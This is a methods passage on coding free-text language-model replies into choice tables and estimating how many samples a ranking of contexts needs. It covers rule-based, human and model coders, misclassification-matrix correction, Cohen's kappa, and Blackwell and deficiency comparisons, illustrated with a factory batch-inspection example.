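A text rule searches the reply for a pattern, such as the last word in capitals. It is free to run and always gives the same reply the same code, but it ignores the context. It works well when the replies are formulaic. In the diaper experiment of *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, ten opening patterns covered about 95% of GPT-4o's 16,000 answers, and the rule only had to find the first token that determined the choice.

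Rules fail on replies that their writers didn't foresee, such as "I would not REJECT this batch". *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) had to repair a refusal detector that missed replies with a curly apostrophe. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), a worse fault caused the program to store ratings for only 15.6% of 67,340 calls to GPT-5. The researchers had already built hypotheses on the resulting figures, but they could correct the figures because they had saved every raw reply.

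The failures are rarely spread evenly. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a rule failed to find an answer in 5.2% of a small Llama 3 model's replies to an easy science test and in 47.4% of its replies to a much harder exam. A rule could likewise fail more often after vague notes than after notes about cracks. Formatting also differs between models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B scored higher than Qwen3 32B on a general knowledge exam when a text rule coded the answers, but lower when human coders or a model coder did.

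### Human coders

People can code answers that contain negation, hedging or odd formatting. They work from a *codebook*, which defines each action and settles borderline cases in advance, for example by counting "hold for inspection" as UNCLEAR. Two people should code the same answers independently so the experimenter can see how often they agree.

Raw agreement misleads when one action dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two coders would reach by chance if each kept their own overall shares:

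$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two coders agree on 90% of answers and each uses REJECT half the time, $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. For sound batches with the photograph, 95% of answers are ACCEPT, so $p_e$ is 0.905 and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of −0.05, slightly worse than chance. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) illustrates the same problem with a set of ratings in which a coder who always answers 5 is right 89% of the time.

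Human codes also contain errors. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) compared grades on 570 students' exams. Two human graders differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average, while the best model's average error was 1.64. Refusals are especially hard to code. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes replies that called an activity illegal and suggested a lawful alternative, but never openly declined. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether such replies were refusals.

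### A second model as coder

A language model can act as the coder, reading the reply and the codebook and returning a category. These categories can be as stable as answers given in a forced format. When Ahnert and colleagues had models classify their own free-text survey answers, the largest models scored 0.76 for agreement across orders and labels, about the same as the 0.74 for forced-format answers.

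But the codes depend on the coder's instructions. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble telling models to grade strictly, and 14 of 17 open-weight models went badly wrong. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested rewording alone, giving 25 models 880 items under two equivalent instructions. Each instruction was repeated to separate the effect of wording from random variation. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most when the model rated items from one to five. That favours asking for a category instead of a score.

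A model asked to classify answers without definitions uses its own. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) criticises instructions like "Classify as protest: yes/no" because they leave the coder to decide what a protest is. "Did the answer reject the batch?" likewise leaves the model to decide what counts as rejecting.

Using two model coders doesn't replace human validation, because models can make the same mistakes. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a Llama model wrongly filed 15 of 50 miscellaneous documents under assassination. A Gemma model made the same error on nine documents, all among those 15. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked a set of labels, and 26% of the invalid ones were missed by all 14.

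Comparisons of answer formats often also change how the answers are coded. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Mistral model was the most biased of three with closed options and the least biased with open answers. According to the paper, overcautious coding of the open answers may explain part of the drop in measured bias.

### Grouping answers by meaning

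An older line of work groups answers by meaning instead of using fixed categories. Kuhn and colleagues introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues added a version in 2024 that needs only the sampled text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the procedure, which puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. If group $k$ has a share $f_k$ of the answers, the entropy is $-\sum_k f_k \ln f_k$, which is zero when all answers mean the same thing.

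Later methods refine the grouping or the estimate. Some measure how similar two answers are in meaning instead of using a yes-or-no test, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) explains. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects for meanings that a small sample misses and checks automatic groupings against human ones. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) notes that merging distinct meanings makes a model look more certain than it is, while splitting paraphrases makes it look less certain.

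These methods measure how uncertain a model is about one prompt. They don't produce a choice table, because each prompt gets its own groups and the table needs the same columns for every prompt. Also, answers with different meanings can be the same action. "Scrap it, two samples have cracks" doesn't entail "Scrap it, the sensor readings drifted", but both count as REJECT. Grouping is still useful in a pilot run, to find kinds of answer that the codebook doesn't cover.

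### Coding errors as a garbling

Let $C$ be the coder's *misclassification matrix*, with a row for each true action and a column for each recorded one. If errors depend only on the answer, the recorded table is the true table multiplied by $C$. For a coder that gets one REJECT in ten and one ACCEPT in ten wrong, context A becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.74 & 0.26 \\ 0.26 & 0.74 \end{pmatrix}$$

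The coder is another clerk with a die, and these errors can only lose information.

With two actions and $p \ge q$ in both tables, a true ranking survives coding errors if the coder is better than chance and has the same $C$ in both contexts, but a false ranking can still appear. For example, if the photograph's 0.60 is lowered to 0.59, it doesn't rank above the sensor log. With one coding error in ten, the recorded tables are (0.572, 0.14) for the photograph and (0.66, 0.34) for the log. The photograph's ratios are then 4.09 and 2.01, against 1.94 and 1.94 for the log, so the photograph appears to rank above it. With more than two actions, using the same coding rule in both contexts can even reverse a ranking, as it did when the experimenter recorded refusals as "not rejected".

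### Three ways that coding breaks a ranking

The first is a coder that is more accurate on one context than on another. If the coder reads every answer to the log correctly but gets one in six answers to the note wrong, the recorded tables are equal. If its error rate on the note is any higher, the log ranks above the note. This could happen if notes lead to long, hedged replies and logs lead to short ones. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) documents a number-reading rule that was built for English decimal points and so risked misreading answers in French and German.

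A coder whose errors average zero can still bias a comparison between groups. In a worked example in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a coder is too generous by $\delta/2$ in one group and too harsh by $\delta/2$ in the other, so the estimated difference between the groups is off by $\delta$. The remedy is to compare error rates across contexts and states on a hand-coded sample. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) ran such a check by ethnicity on one dataset. The model coder disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black annotators and with 23% to 30% of those from other groups.

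The second is a coder that sees the context and infers the state. If a model answers "Hard to say" to every inspector's note, its replies contain no information. But a helpful coder who sees the note may resolve them by recording REJECT if the note mentions cracks and ACCEPT otherwise. Three in four notes on defective batches mention cracks and none on sound batches do, so the recorded table is (0.75, 0). This ranks above the sensor log's table, even though all of its information comes from the coder.

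Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, measured how visible context affects model coders by having each one rate the same answer twice, once alone and once alongside the other responses that had influenced that answer. Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the other responses were correct and lower ones when they were wrong. Four other models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite, so no single adjustment would remove the effect across models. Asking the coder for its reasons won't help much. In *Value Leakage* (2026), labels showing which model had written each answer biased the graders, and none of 1,500 transcripts mentioned it.

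The coder should therefore get the reply without the note, the state or the name of the context. Replies often quote the note, though, so a blind coder can still learn a good deal about the batch from a reply like "Two samples have cracks, so it's hard to say." A manager who reads full replies could use that information too, but it isn't part of the verdict. If the table is meant to describe verdicts, the coder should see only the final line.

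The third is a set of categories drawn up after reading the answers. Suppose there are 200 answers, 100 from each state, and 20 unusual phrases each occur in five of them, independently of the state. The chance that at least one phrase has all five occurrences in the same state is about 70%. If the experimenter notices this and gives that phrase its own category, the resulting action seems to identify the state with certainty. Choosing the coder afterwards is just as dangerous. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that in 94.4% of comparisons with no real difference, at least one combination of coder model and instructions produced a significant difference. The experimenter should use pilot batches to write the codebook and choose the coder, then keep both fixed.

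### Dropping unclear answers

Many studies discard answers that they can't code and rescale the rest, which misleads in the same way as normalising token probabilities when coverage is low. Suppose a context produces this table:

| | REJECT | ACCEPT | UNCLEAR | REJECT after dropping UNCLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Sound | 2% | 18% | 80% | 10% |

Dropping the unclear answers raises the gap in REJECT rates from 8 percentage points to 40. If half the batches are defective and either mistake carries a loss of 1, a manager's average loss is 0.46 per batch, higher than the 0.30 calculated from the rescaled table, because she gets a verdict on only one batch in five.

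Dropping refusals can also erase information. For example, a model might refuse on 60% of defective batches and 10% of sound ones, and otherwise answer REJECT and ACCEPT equally often. Without the refusals, the table is (0.50, 0.50) and looks worthless. But a manager who keeps them can treat a refusal as a sign of a defect and lose only 0.25 per batch.

The share of uncodable answers often depends on the experimental condition. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' yes-or-no judgements, could not code 7.09% of 84,088 replies. The rate differed between conditions by far more than chance would explain, and it ranged across models from 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 28.4% for Qwen3 30B. *AMEL* recalculated its main result twice, first assigning every uncoded reply the value that would most strengthen the effect and then the value that would most weaken it. The effect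 had the same direction both times, but its size remained uncertain.

The same bounds work for a choice table when the *coder* has failed, for example by returning an empty code. An answer that is actually unclear doesn't need bounds, because the manager would have received UNCLEAR. Bellibatlu and colleagues separate refusals from unreadable output for a similar reason.

### Correcting the table with human labels

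If people code a random sample of the answers, the experimenter can estimate $C$ and undo its effect. With $R$ for the recorded table, the corrected one is

$$\hat P = R\,C^{-1}$$

For the coder with one error in ten, the inverse is

$$C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.125 & -0.125 \\ -0.125 & 1.125 \end{pmatrix}$$

and 0.74 becomes 0.74 × 1.125 − 0.26 × 0.125 = 0.80. With two actions, this is the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take from a 1978 paper on diagnostic tests by Rogan and Gladen. Let $r$ be the recorded share of REJECT, $e_0$ the share of ACCEPTs that the coder records as REJECT, and $e_1$ the share of REJECTs that it records as ACCEPT. Then

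$$\hat p = \frac{r - e_0}{1 - e_0 - e_1}$$

Correcting with the probability that a recorded REJECT is right would be a mistake, because that probability depends on the mix of true answers. It is 0.72/0.74, or 97%, on defective batches and 0.18/0.26, or 69%, on sound ones, although the coder is equally accurate on both. Lee and colleagues show that several popular corrections, including prediction-powered inference, become biased when the hand-coded sample has a different mix of true answers from the data. The two rows of a choice table have different mixes almost by definition.

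The correction makes the estimate noisier. Dividing by 0.8 multiplies the standard error by 1.25, so the experimenter needs 1.25², or about 1.6, times as many draws to match the precision of the uncorrected frequency. Matching the precision of a perfect coder takes even more draws, because coding errors also push the recorded frequencies towards 50%, where they vary more. It takes 1.9 times as many draws for a true probability of 0.80, and 4.0 times as many for the 5% of sound batches that the model rejects with the photograph. The photograph's REJECT ratio depends on that small probability.

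The estimated matrix adds error of its own. If people have coded $m_1$ true REJECTs and $m_0$ true ACCEPTs, and the table rests on $n$ independent draws, Lee and colleagues' formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\dfrac{e_0(1-e_0)}{m_0} + \hat p^2\,\dfrac{e_1(1-e_1)}{m_1}}{(1-e_0-e_1)^2}$$

With 200 draws and a true probability of 0.80, the standard error is 0.028 for a perfect coder. For the coder with one error in ten, it is 0.039 if $C$ is known and 0.050 if $C$ is estimated from 100 hand-coded answers of each kind.

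*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) instead calibrates a model's numerical scores against human labels, and its confidence intervals were nine times narrower than those from the misclassification matrix. But when the mix of true answers changed, its estimates were off by as much as 0.14 in either direction, while the matrix correction was off by no more than 0.007 on average. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) replaces human labels with three or more imperfect coders. Such methods usually need coders that make errors independently, and the Llama and Gemma coders clearly did not.

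### How accurate model coders are

Models can make few mistakes when the categories are simple. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) had a model sort uses of the verb "consider" by grammatical form, and found 12 mistakes in 1,428 lines. It also calculated how much correcting every mistake would change the reported proportions, which is useful to know for any choice table. In *EuroLLM-22B*, the model coder's scores correlated with human judgements at above 96%. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* covers harder questions, about whether replies were safe, and reports discrepancies in about one evaluation in ten.

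Harder judgements give worse results. When four open-weight coders in Guerra and colleagues' study rated the quality of the same answers, their agreement was 0.235 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They gave high ratings to 97.5% of the answers known to be correct when they had an answer key, but to only 73.3% when they didn't. Coders would probably do better in the factory case, because deciding whether a reply says to scrap a batch is easier than deciding whether the reply is true. Still, the experimenter can copy the study's method by mixing in test replies whose action is known, including hedged ones.

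A small validation sample can't rule out a substantial error rate. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a clinician review 16 cases. Even a perfect score on 16 answers is compatible with an error rate of 17%, which is enough to eliminate the note's lead over the log.

Lee and colleagues also work out when a model coder is worth using, since the people who validate it could instead code a sample of answers themselves. If the coder is equally accurate on both actions, correcting for its errors beats hand-coding alone only when it is right more than 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, correction is better for true probabilities between 0.17 and 0.83, which includes the note's 0.80 and 0.20 but not the photograph's 0.05. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

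For the factory, the reliable arrangement that takes the least work combines the routes. The model reasons freely and ends with a line containing one of the offered verdicts. A text rule extracts the verdict from that line, and two people who don't know the context or the state code every reply the rule can't read. They also code a random sample of the replies it could read, 100 from each state in each context, mixed in with the others so that they can't tell them apart. If the rule makes different errors in the two contexts, each table needs its own matrix.

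## How many samples a ranking of contexts needs

Even if the coder makes no mistakes, a choice table from a real model is uncertain, because each entry is a frequency from a limited number of samples. A ranking compares several of these frequencies, so chance can produce a ranking where none exists, hide a real one, or make a useless context look useful.

### One cell

Suppose the model rejects with probability $p$ in some state, and the experimenter takes $n$ independent draws. The observed share $\hat p$ then has a standard error of

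$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the inspector's note on defective batches, $p$ is 0.80, so 200 draws give a standard error of 0.028. In 95% of experiments the observed share will be between about 0.745 and 0.855.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, solve this for the number of draws that brings the estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth 95% of the time:

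$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The worst case is $p = 0.5$, which takes 96 draws for a margin of 0.10 and 384 for a margin of 0.05.

They warn that intervals of this kind are unreliable when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, and suggest the Wilson interval as an alternative. With $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

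If the photograph leads to 10 REJECTs in 200 draws on sound batches, the simple interval runs from 0.020 to 0.080 and the Wilson interval from 0.027 to 0.090.

Any probability of a REJECT up to 1.5% has at least a 5% chance of producing no REJECTs in 200 draws. But when the draws for a sound batch contain none, the simple interval has zero width and includes only a probability of zero. If the model rejects 60% of defective batches, the estimated ratio after a REJECT is then infinite, while the true ratio could be as low as 0.60/0.015, or 40. An experimenter who treats the estimate of zero as exact would therefore rule out any ranking that places a context with finite ratios above this one.

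### One row, and the ratio between two rows

The factory's table has four actions, and the four frequencies in a row must add up to 1. A sample with too many REJECTs therefore has too few of at least one other action, so the errors in a row are not independent.

A sample can also miss rare actions. In Garcia-Lorite and Merino's experiment on the best album ever, when the prompt said that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, the model named 7 different albums in 50 draws and 11 in 300. Entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are, rose only from 1.74 to 1.85 bits. A summary measure can therefore level off long before the sample includes every action, and the missing actions can affect a Blackwell ranking.

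The Blackwell test uses ratios between the rows. A ratio's error is easiest to work out on the logarithmic scale:

$$\text{standard error of } \ln\frac{\hat p}{\hat q} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-p}{p} + \frac{1-q}{q}\right)}$$

With 200 draws per state, the 95% interval for the note's ratio of 4 runs from 3.0 to 5.3, and the interval for the photograph's ratio of 12 runs from 6.5 to 22.

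### Telling two probabilities apart

Suppose the experimenter wants to show that the model rejects more defective batches after the note (0.80) than after the sensor log (0.70). For a test at the 5% level to find the difference in 80% of experiments, each context needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.37}{0.01} \approx 290$$

independent draws. Over two states and two contexts that makes 1,160. If the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.70, each context would need about 1,250 draws per state.

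### Instances against repeats

These numbers assume that each draw comes from a new text. Repeated draws from one note add less. Let the probability of REJECT vary between notes with mean $P$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $m$ notes and $k$ draws per note, the variance of the overall frequency is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{P(1-P) - \sigma^2}{mk}$$

More draws per note reduce only the second term. For $P = 0.80$ and $\sigma = 0.20$, the same thousand draws give very different results:

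| Notes | Draws per note | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.064 | 39 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.023 | 308 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.013 | 1,000 |

Treating all the draws as independent would give 0.013 in every row. With ten notes, the resulting intervals would be five times too narrow.

The last column is the number of draws divided by $1 + (k-1)r$, where $r = \sigma^2/[P(1-P)]$ is the correlation between two draws from the same note, here 0.25. Ten notes are equivalent to at most 40 independent draws, however many times each note is repeated.

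Drawing more than once from the same note still makes sense when new notes are expensive. If writing and checking a note costs as much as $c$ draws, about $\sqrt{c(1-r)/r}$ draws per note gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget. For $r = 0.25$ and $c = 12$, that is six draws per note.

Draws from one note must also be independent given that note. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that nobody can verify this for a closed model behind a commercial interface, and a text watermark could make the draws dependent.

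### Worthless contexts that look informative

Mutual information measures how much the answers reduce uncertainty about the state, on average. With half the batches defective, its true value is 0.193 nats for the note and 0.082 for the log. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.) Calculated from observed frequencies, it comes out too high on average, because chance differences between the rows look like information. For $N$ independent draws in total, the excess is roughly

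$$\frac{(\text{states}-1)(\text{actions}-1)}{2N}$$

With two states, four actions and 20 draws per state, this excess is 3/80, or 0.0375 nats, almost half of the log's true information. A context with no information about the state would appear to have that much. With 200 draws per state, the excess falls to 0.004 nats.

The same bias affects the estimated value of the answers to a manager, because she picks the best response to each answer after looking at the table. Suppose the true table is (0.50, 0.50) and the experimenter takes 20 draws per state. The two estimated probabilities will differ by about 0.13 on average. A manager who takes each answer as a sign of the state where it appeared more often will seem to be right 56% of the time, although her true accuracy is 50%.

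Repeated draws from the same note make the bias larger than the formula gives. For a worthless context with two actions, ten notes per state and 100 draws per note, the formula gives an excess of 0.00025 nats. If draws from the same note have a correlation of 0.25, the true excess is about 26 times as large.

Yang and colleagues correct a similar bias in the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a stated confidence and a model's success rate. Estimating a success rate $\mu$ from $k$ draws adds $\mu(1-\mu)/k$ to the score on average, so they subtract an estimate of that amount. In their study, the correction never changes which method of stating confidence scores best, because every method is scored against the same estimated success rates. Contexts don't share their errors in this way, and the upward bias is larger for a context with fewer notes, fewer draws or more kinds of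 answer, so the experimenter should keep all three equal.

A shuffled-state test measures the bias directly. The experimenter randomly reassigns the labels "defective" and "sound" among the notes, keeps all the draws from one note together, and recalculates the mutual information. The average over a thousand shuffles shows how much information appears by chance. The share of shuffles that equal or exceed the original value is the p-value for the hypothesis that the context is uninformative.

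Shuffling single draws instead of whole notes would ignore the differences between notes and give p-values that are too small. When whole notes are shuffled, three notes per state allow only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels everywhere gives the same mutual information, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, no matter how many draws each note gets. With four notes per state, it is 2/70, or about 0.03.

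### Identical contexts that look ranked

Even though the Blackwell order is demanding, finding that one estimated table ranks above another is not strong evidence that the true tables rank the same way. If two contexts both have the true table (0.80, 0.20), one estimated table will rank strictly above the other about two times in three, however many draws the experimenter takes.

To see why, compare the estimated ratios on the logarithmic scale:

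$$D_1 = \ln\frac{\hat p_A}{\hat q_A} - \ln\frac{\hat p_B}{\hat q_B}, \qquad D_2 = \ln\frac{1-\hat q_A}{1-\hat p_A} - \ln\frac{1-\hat q_B}{1-\hat p_B}$$

By the two-ratio test, A appears to rank above B if both differences are positive and below B if both are negative. If their signs differ, neither appears to rank above the other.

When the true tables are equal, $D_1$ and $D_2$ contain only sampling error, and positive and negative values are equally likely for each. If they were independent, they would have the same sign half the time. But they depend on the same four frequencies. If $\hat p_A$ happens to be too high by a small amount $e$, then $D_1$ rises by about $e/p$ and $D_2$ by about $e/(1-p)$. Since the variance of $\hat p_A$ is $p(1-p)/n$, this error contributes $1/n$ to the covariance between $D_1$ and $D_2$. The other three frequencies contribute the same amount, which gives

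$$\operatorname{Cov}(D_1,D_2) \approx \frac{4}{n}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(D_1) \approx \frac{2}{n}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}+\frac{1-q}{q}\right), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(D_2) \approx \frac{2}{n}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

At (0.80, 0.20), both variances are $8.5/n$, so the correlation $\rho$ is 4/8.5, or 0.47. Two normal variables with mean zero have the same sign with probability

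$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi} = 0.66$$

The number of draws cancels out of the correlation. More draws make both differences smaller but don't change the chance that their signs agree.

The problem can be even worse for two contexts that contain no information. If both true tables are (0.50, 0.50), the correlation is 1, and in a large sample one context almost always appears to rank above the other.

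Chance can also hide a true ranking, regardless of sample size. In the earlier example of pooled models, model 2 had the tables (1.00, 0.40) and (0.50, 0.20), and the second is a garbling of the first. The true ratio after a REJECT is 2.5 in both, but the estimated ratios will differ slightly. In about half of all experiments, the first context will have the lower estimated ratio, so the estimates will miss the ranking.

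### Testing a ranking

The experimenter should calculate a 95% interval for each of $D_1$ and $D_2$, and claim that A ranks above B only if both intervals lie entirely above zero. For the two identical contexts at (0.80, 0.20), requiring this instead of only the right signs lowers the chance of a false ranking from 66% to less than 1%.

Both intervals can stay at 95% even though there are two tests. If A doesn't rank above B, at least one of the true differences is zero or negative, and the interval for that difference lies above zero at most 2.5% of the time. Counting mistakes in the other direction, where B is wrongly ranked above A, raises the limit to 5%. An experimenter who also wants to publish the intervals as a joint claim about both ratios should use 97.5% intervals.

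With several draws per text, the simplest way to get the intervals is to resample by instance:

1. Pick 100 defective batches at random from the 100 in the experiment, allowing the same batch to come up more than once. Do the same for the sound batches.
2. Take every draw that belongs to the chosen batches. If both contexts describe the same batches, keep each batch's note and log together.
3. Recalculate both choice tables, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
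4. Repeat this 2,000 times and use the middle 95% of the values of each difference as its interval.

Keeping the note and the log together can cancel some of the error in the comparison, because a batch with severe cracks may produce both a clear note and a clear log.

This procedure's intervals are nearly a fifth too narrow when there are only about ten instances per state. Resampling also can't produce an answer that never occurred, so if the model never rejected a sound batch after a note, the estimated ratio will be infinite in every resample. The experimenter should then repeat the test, replacing the zero with the highest plausible probability, which is about 3% for 100 notes without a REJECT.

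The number of draws that a claim needs depends on how close its tighter inequality is. The table gives the number of independent draws per state in each context for an 80% chance of success at the 5% level:

| Contexts | To show which has the higher accuracy | To settle the Blackwell comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A (note) and B (log) | 145 | 235, to show that A ranks above B |
| C (photograph) and B (log) | 250 | 108,000, to show that C ranks above B |
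| A (note) and C (photograph) | 1,900 | 215, to show that neither ranks above the other |

In the second row, ranking the contexts requires distinguishing a ratio of 2.375 from one of 2.333, which takes over 400 times as many draws as confirming the accuracy gap. In the third row, the accuracies are close, but the ratios clearly point in opposite directions. Coding errors increase the number of draws needed in every case.

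The factory specification falls short of the sample size in the first row. Its 200 draws per state at each cost ratio come from only 100 batches. If two draws from the same text have a correlation of 0.25, the 200 draws are equivalent to 160 independent ones. If we ignore any effect of order and any gain from shared batches, the experiment has only about a 60% chance of confirming that A ranks above B. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 150 batches per state.

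Comparing more contexts creates more chances for error. Ten contexts form 45 pairs. If all ten had the same true table, (0.80, 0.20), about 30 of the pairs would still appear ranked on the signs alone. Either context in a pair could rank above the other, so there are 90 possible claims, and a simple correction tests each at a level of 0.05/90. This raises the number of draws needed to show that A ranks above B from 235 to about 470.

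An experimenter who claims that the note ranks above the log at all five cost ratios doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because every test must succeed for the claim to hold. An experimenter who claims a ranking at whichever cost ratio shows one should correct for all five tests.

### Larger tables

An exact garbling rarely fits the estimates in a larger table, so the experimenter has to measure how close the best one comes. Suppose the model rejects good, marginal and bad batches with frequencies 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 in one context and 0.24, 0.49 and 0.78 in another. Any rule for corrupting the first context's answers must put the frequency for marginal batches halfway between the other two, but the midpoint of 0.24 and 0.78 is 0.51. A rule that produces 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77 still comes within 0.01 of each frequency in the second context.

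The statistician Lucien Le Cam turned this kind of near miss into a measure called *deficiency*. It is the smallest error that the best garbling leaves in the state where it fits worst:

$$\delta(A,B) = \min_G \max_s \frac12 \sum_b \left| \sum_a P(a \mid s, A)\,G_{ab} - P(b \mid s, B) \right|$$

In the example, the deficiency $\delta(A,B)$ is 0.01. Deficiency is zero exactly when A ranks at least as high as B. If the manager's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, she does at most $\delta(A,B)$ worse with A's answers than with B's in any decision problem.

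A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, finds the deficiency. It uses an extra variable $t_{sb}$ for the size of each mismatch and another, $d$, for the worst total:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } \; & d \\
\text{subject to } \; & -t_{sb} \le \sum_a P(a \mid s, A)\,G_{ab} - P(b \mid s, B) \le t_{sb} && \text{for all } s, b \\
& \tfrac12 \sum_b t_{sb} \le d && \text{for all } s \\
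& \sum_b G_{ab} = 1, \quad G_{ab} \ge 0 && \text{for all } a, b
\end{aligned}$$

With two states and four actions, this problem has 25 variables, and a computer can solve it almost instantly. The deficiency is in units of payoff, unlike the residual from QuantEcon's code.

For the factory's contexts, $\delta(A,B)$ is 0 and $\delta(B,A)$ is 0.10. Between the note and the photograph, $\delta(A,C)$ is 0.08 and $\delta(C,A)$ is 0.096, so neither ranks above the other. A manager who can have only one of those two loses at most a tenth of her payoff range by choosing the wrong one.

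Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, propose another graded measure, the *informativeness gap*. For two predictors that each give a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, the gap is the largest payoff advantage that one offers over the other in any decision problem. To make problems comparable, they require that each action's payoff differ by at most 1 between the two outcomes.

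A predictor is calibrated if, for example, the event happens 80% of the time when the prediction is 80%. A choice table gives such a predictor if we replace each answer with its revealed posterior, the probability of a defect after that answer. For two calibrated predictors, Feng and colleagues prove that the gap is zero exactly when the second is at least as informative in Blackwell's sense. They also prove a simple formula:

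$$\text{gap}(A,B) = 2\max_{t}\,\big[S_A(t) - S_B(t)\big]$$

Here $S_A(t)$ is the average amount by which A's predictions fall below $t$, counting predictions above $t$ as zero. With half the batches defective, A predicts 0.8 or 0.2 and B predicts 0.7 or 0.3, each half the time. At $t = 0.5$ the averages are 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, so the gap is 0.10. That equals the manager's loss of 0.30 with the log minus her loss of 0.20 with the note, counting each error as a loss of 1.

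Unlike deficiency, the gap depends on the base rate. If one batch in ten is defective, the gap falls to 0.053, while $\delta(B,A)$ stays at 0.10. The gap is the better measure for a factory that knows its defect rate, but deficiency is better for a claim that should hold whatever the rate is.

Feng and colleagues also extend the gap to predictors that aren't calibrated, assuming that people take the predictions at face value. That version could compare contexts in which the model states the probability of a defect and the manager believes it. They use the measure to compare language models as forecasters of weather and Bitcoin, rather than to compare contexts given to one model.

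Sampling error pushes both measures upwards, because neither can be negative. For two identical contexts at (0.80, 0.20) with 200 draws per state, the estimated deficiency averages about 0.02. A result of 0.02 therefore doesn't justify rejecting a ranking, and even a result of 0 doesn't prove one. It is better to choose a tolerance in advance, such as 0.05, and resample by instance to find an upper limit for the deficiency. If the limit is below 0.05, the experimenter can claim that replacing B's answers with A's loses at most 5% of the payoff range.

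### Where published sample sizes come from

Four recent papers settled on 100, 190, 300 and 4,616 draws. The numbers differ mainly because the papers estimate different things and use different standards of precision. The table shows what each would achieve here with independent draws:

| Draws | Source | Largest 95% margin for one probability | Chance of confirming that A ranks above B |
|---|---|---|---|
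| 100 | Yang and colleagues | 0.098 | 38% |
| 190 | *Expressing Social Emotions* | 0.071 | 70% |
| 300 | Garcia-Lorite and Merino | 0.057 | 90% |
| 4,616 | Yang | 0.014 | Nearly 100% |

Yang and colleagues wanted to estimate each model's success rate on each question, so repeating the same prompt was the right design. To check that 100 draws were enough, they took 200 draws as a reference and drew smaller samples from them a thousand times. Their methods' scores and ranking were already stable at 100 draws. Each score is an average over many questions, so much of the error on single questions cancels. 100 draws were therefore enough for their purpose, but may not be enough to estimate a single cell of a choice table.

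*Expressing Social Emotions* used a stability test to settle on 190 draws. The researchers chose one prompt they expected to produce varied answers and asked each of five models for 300 ratings. From each set of 300, they repeatedly drew two samples of size $n$ and compared them with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of ratings tends to be higher than another. They looked for the smallest $n$ at which all 20 comparisons gave p-values above 0.05.

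This criterion doesn't measure precision. Both samples come from the same 300 ratings, so there is no real difference to find. The test should therefore give a p-value below 0.05 about one time in twenty at any sample size, and the chance that all 20 comparisons pass is about 36% whether $n$ is 10 or 190.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino used 300 draws as a reference for studying smaller samples, and didn't propose 300 as a rule. They resampled the 300 answers a thousand times at each smaller size. At the same size, the estimates varied more for the prompt with many different answers than for the one with only two. They conclude that no single number suits every case. Because they resampled answers to one prompt at a time, their intervals don't account for differences between instances.

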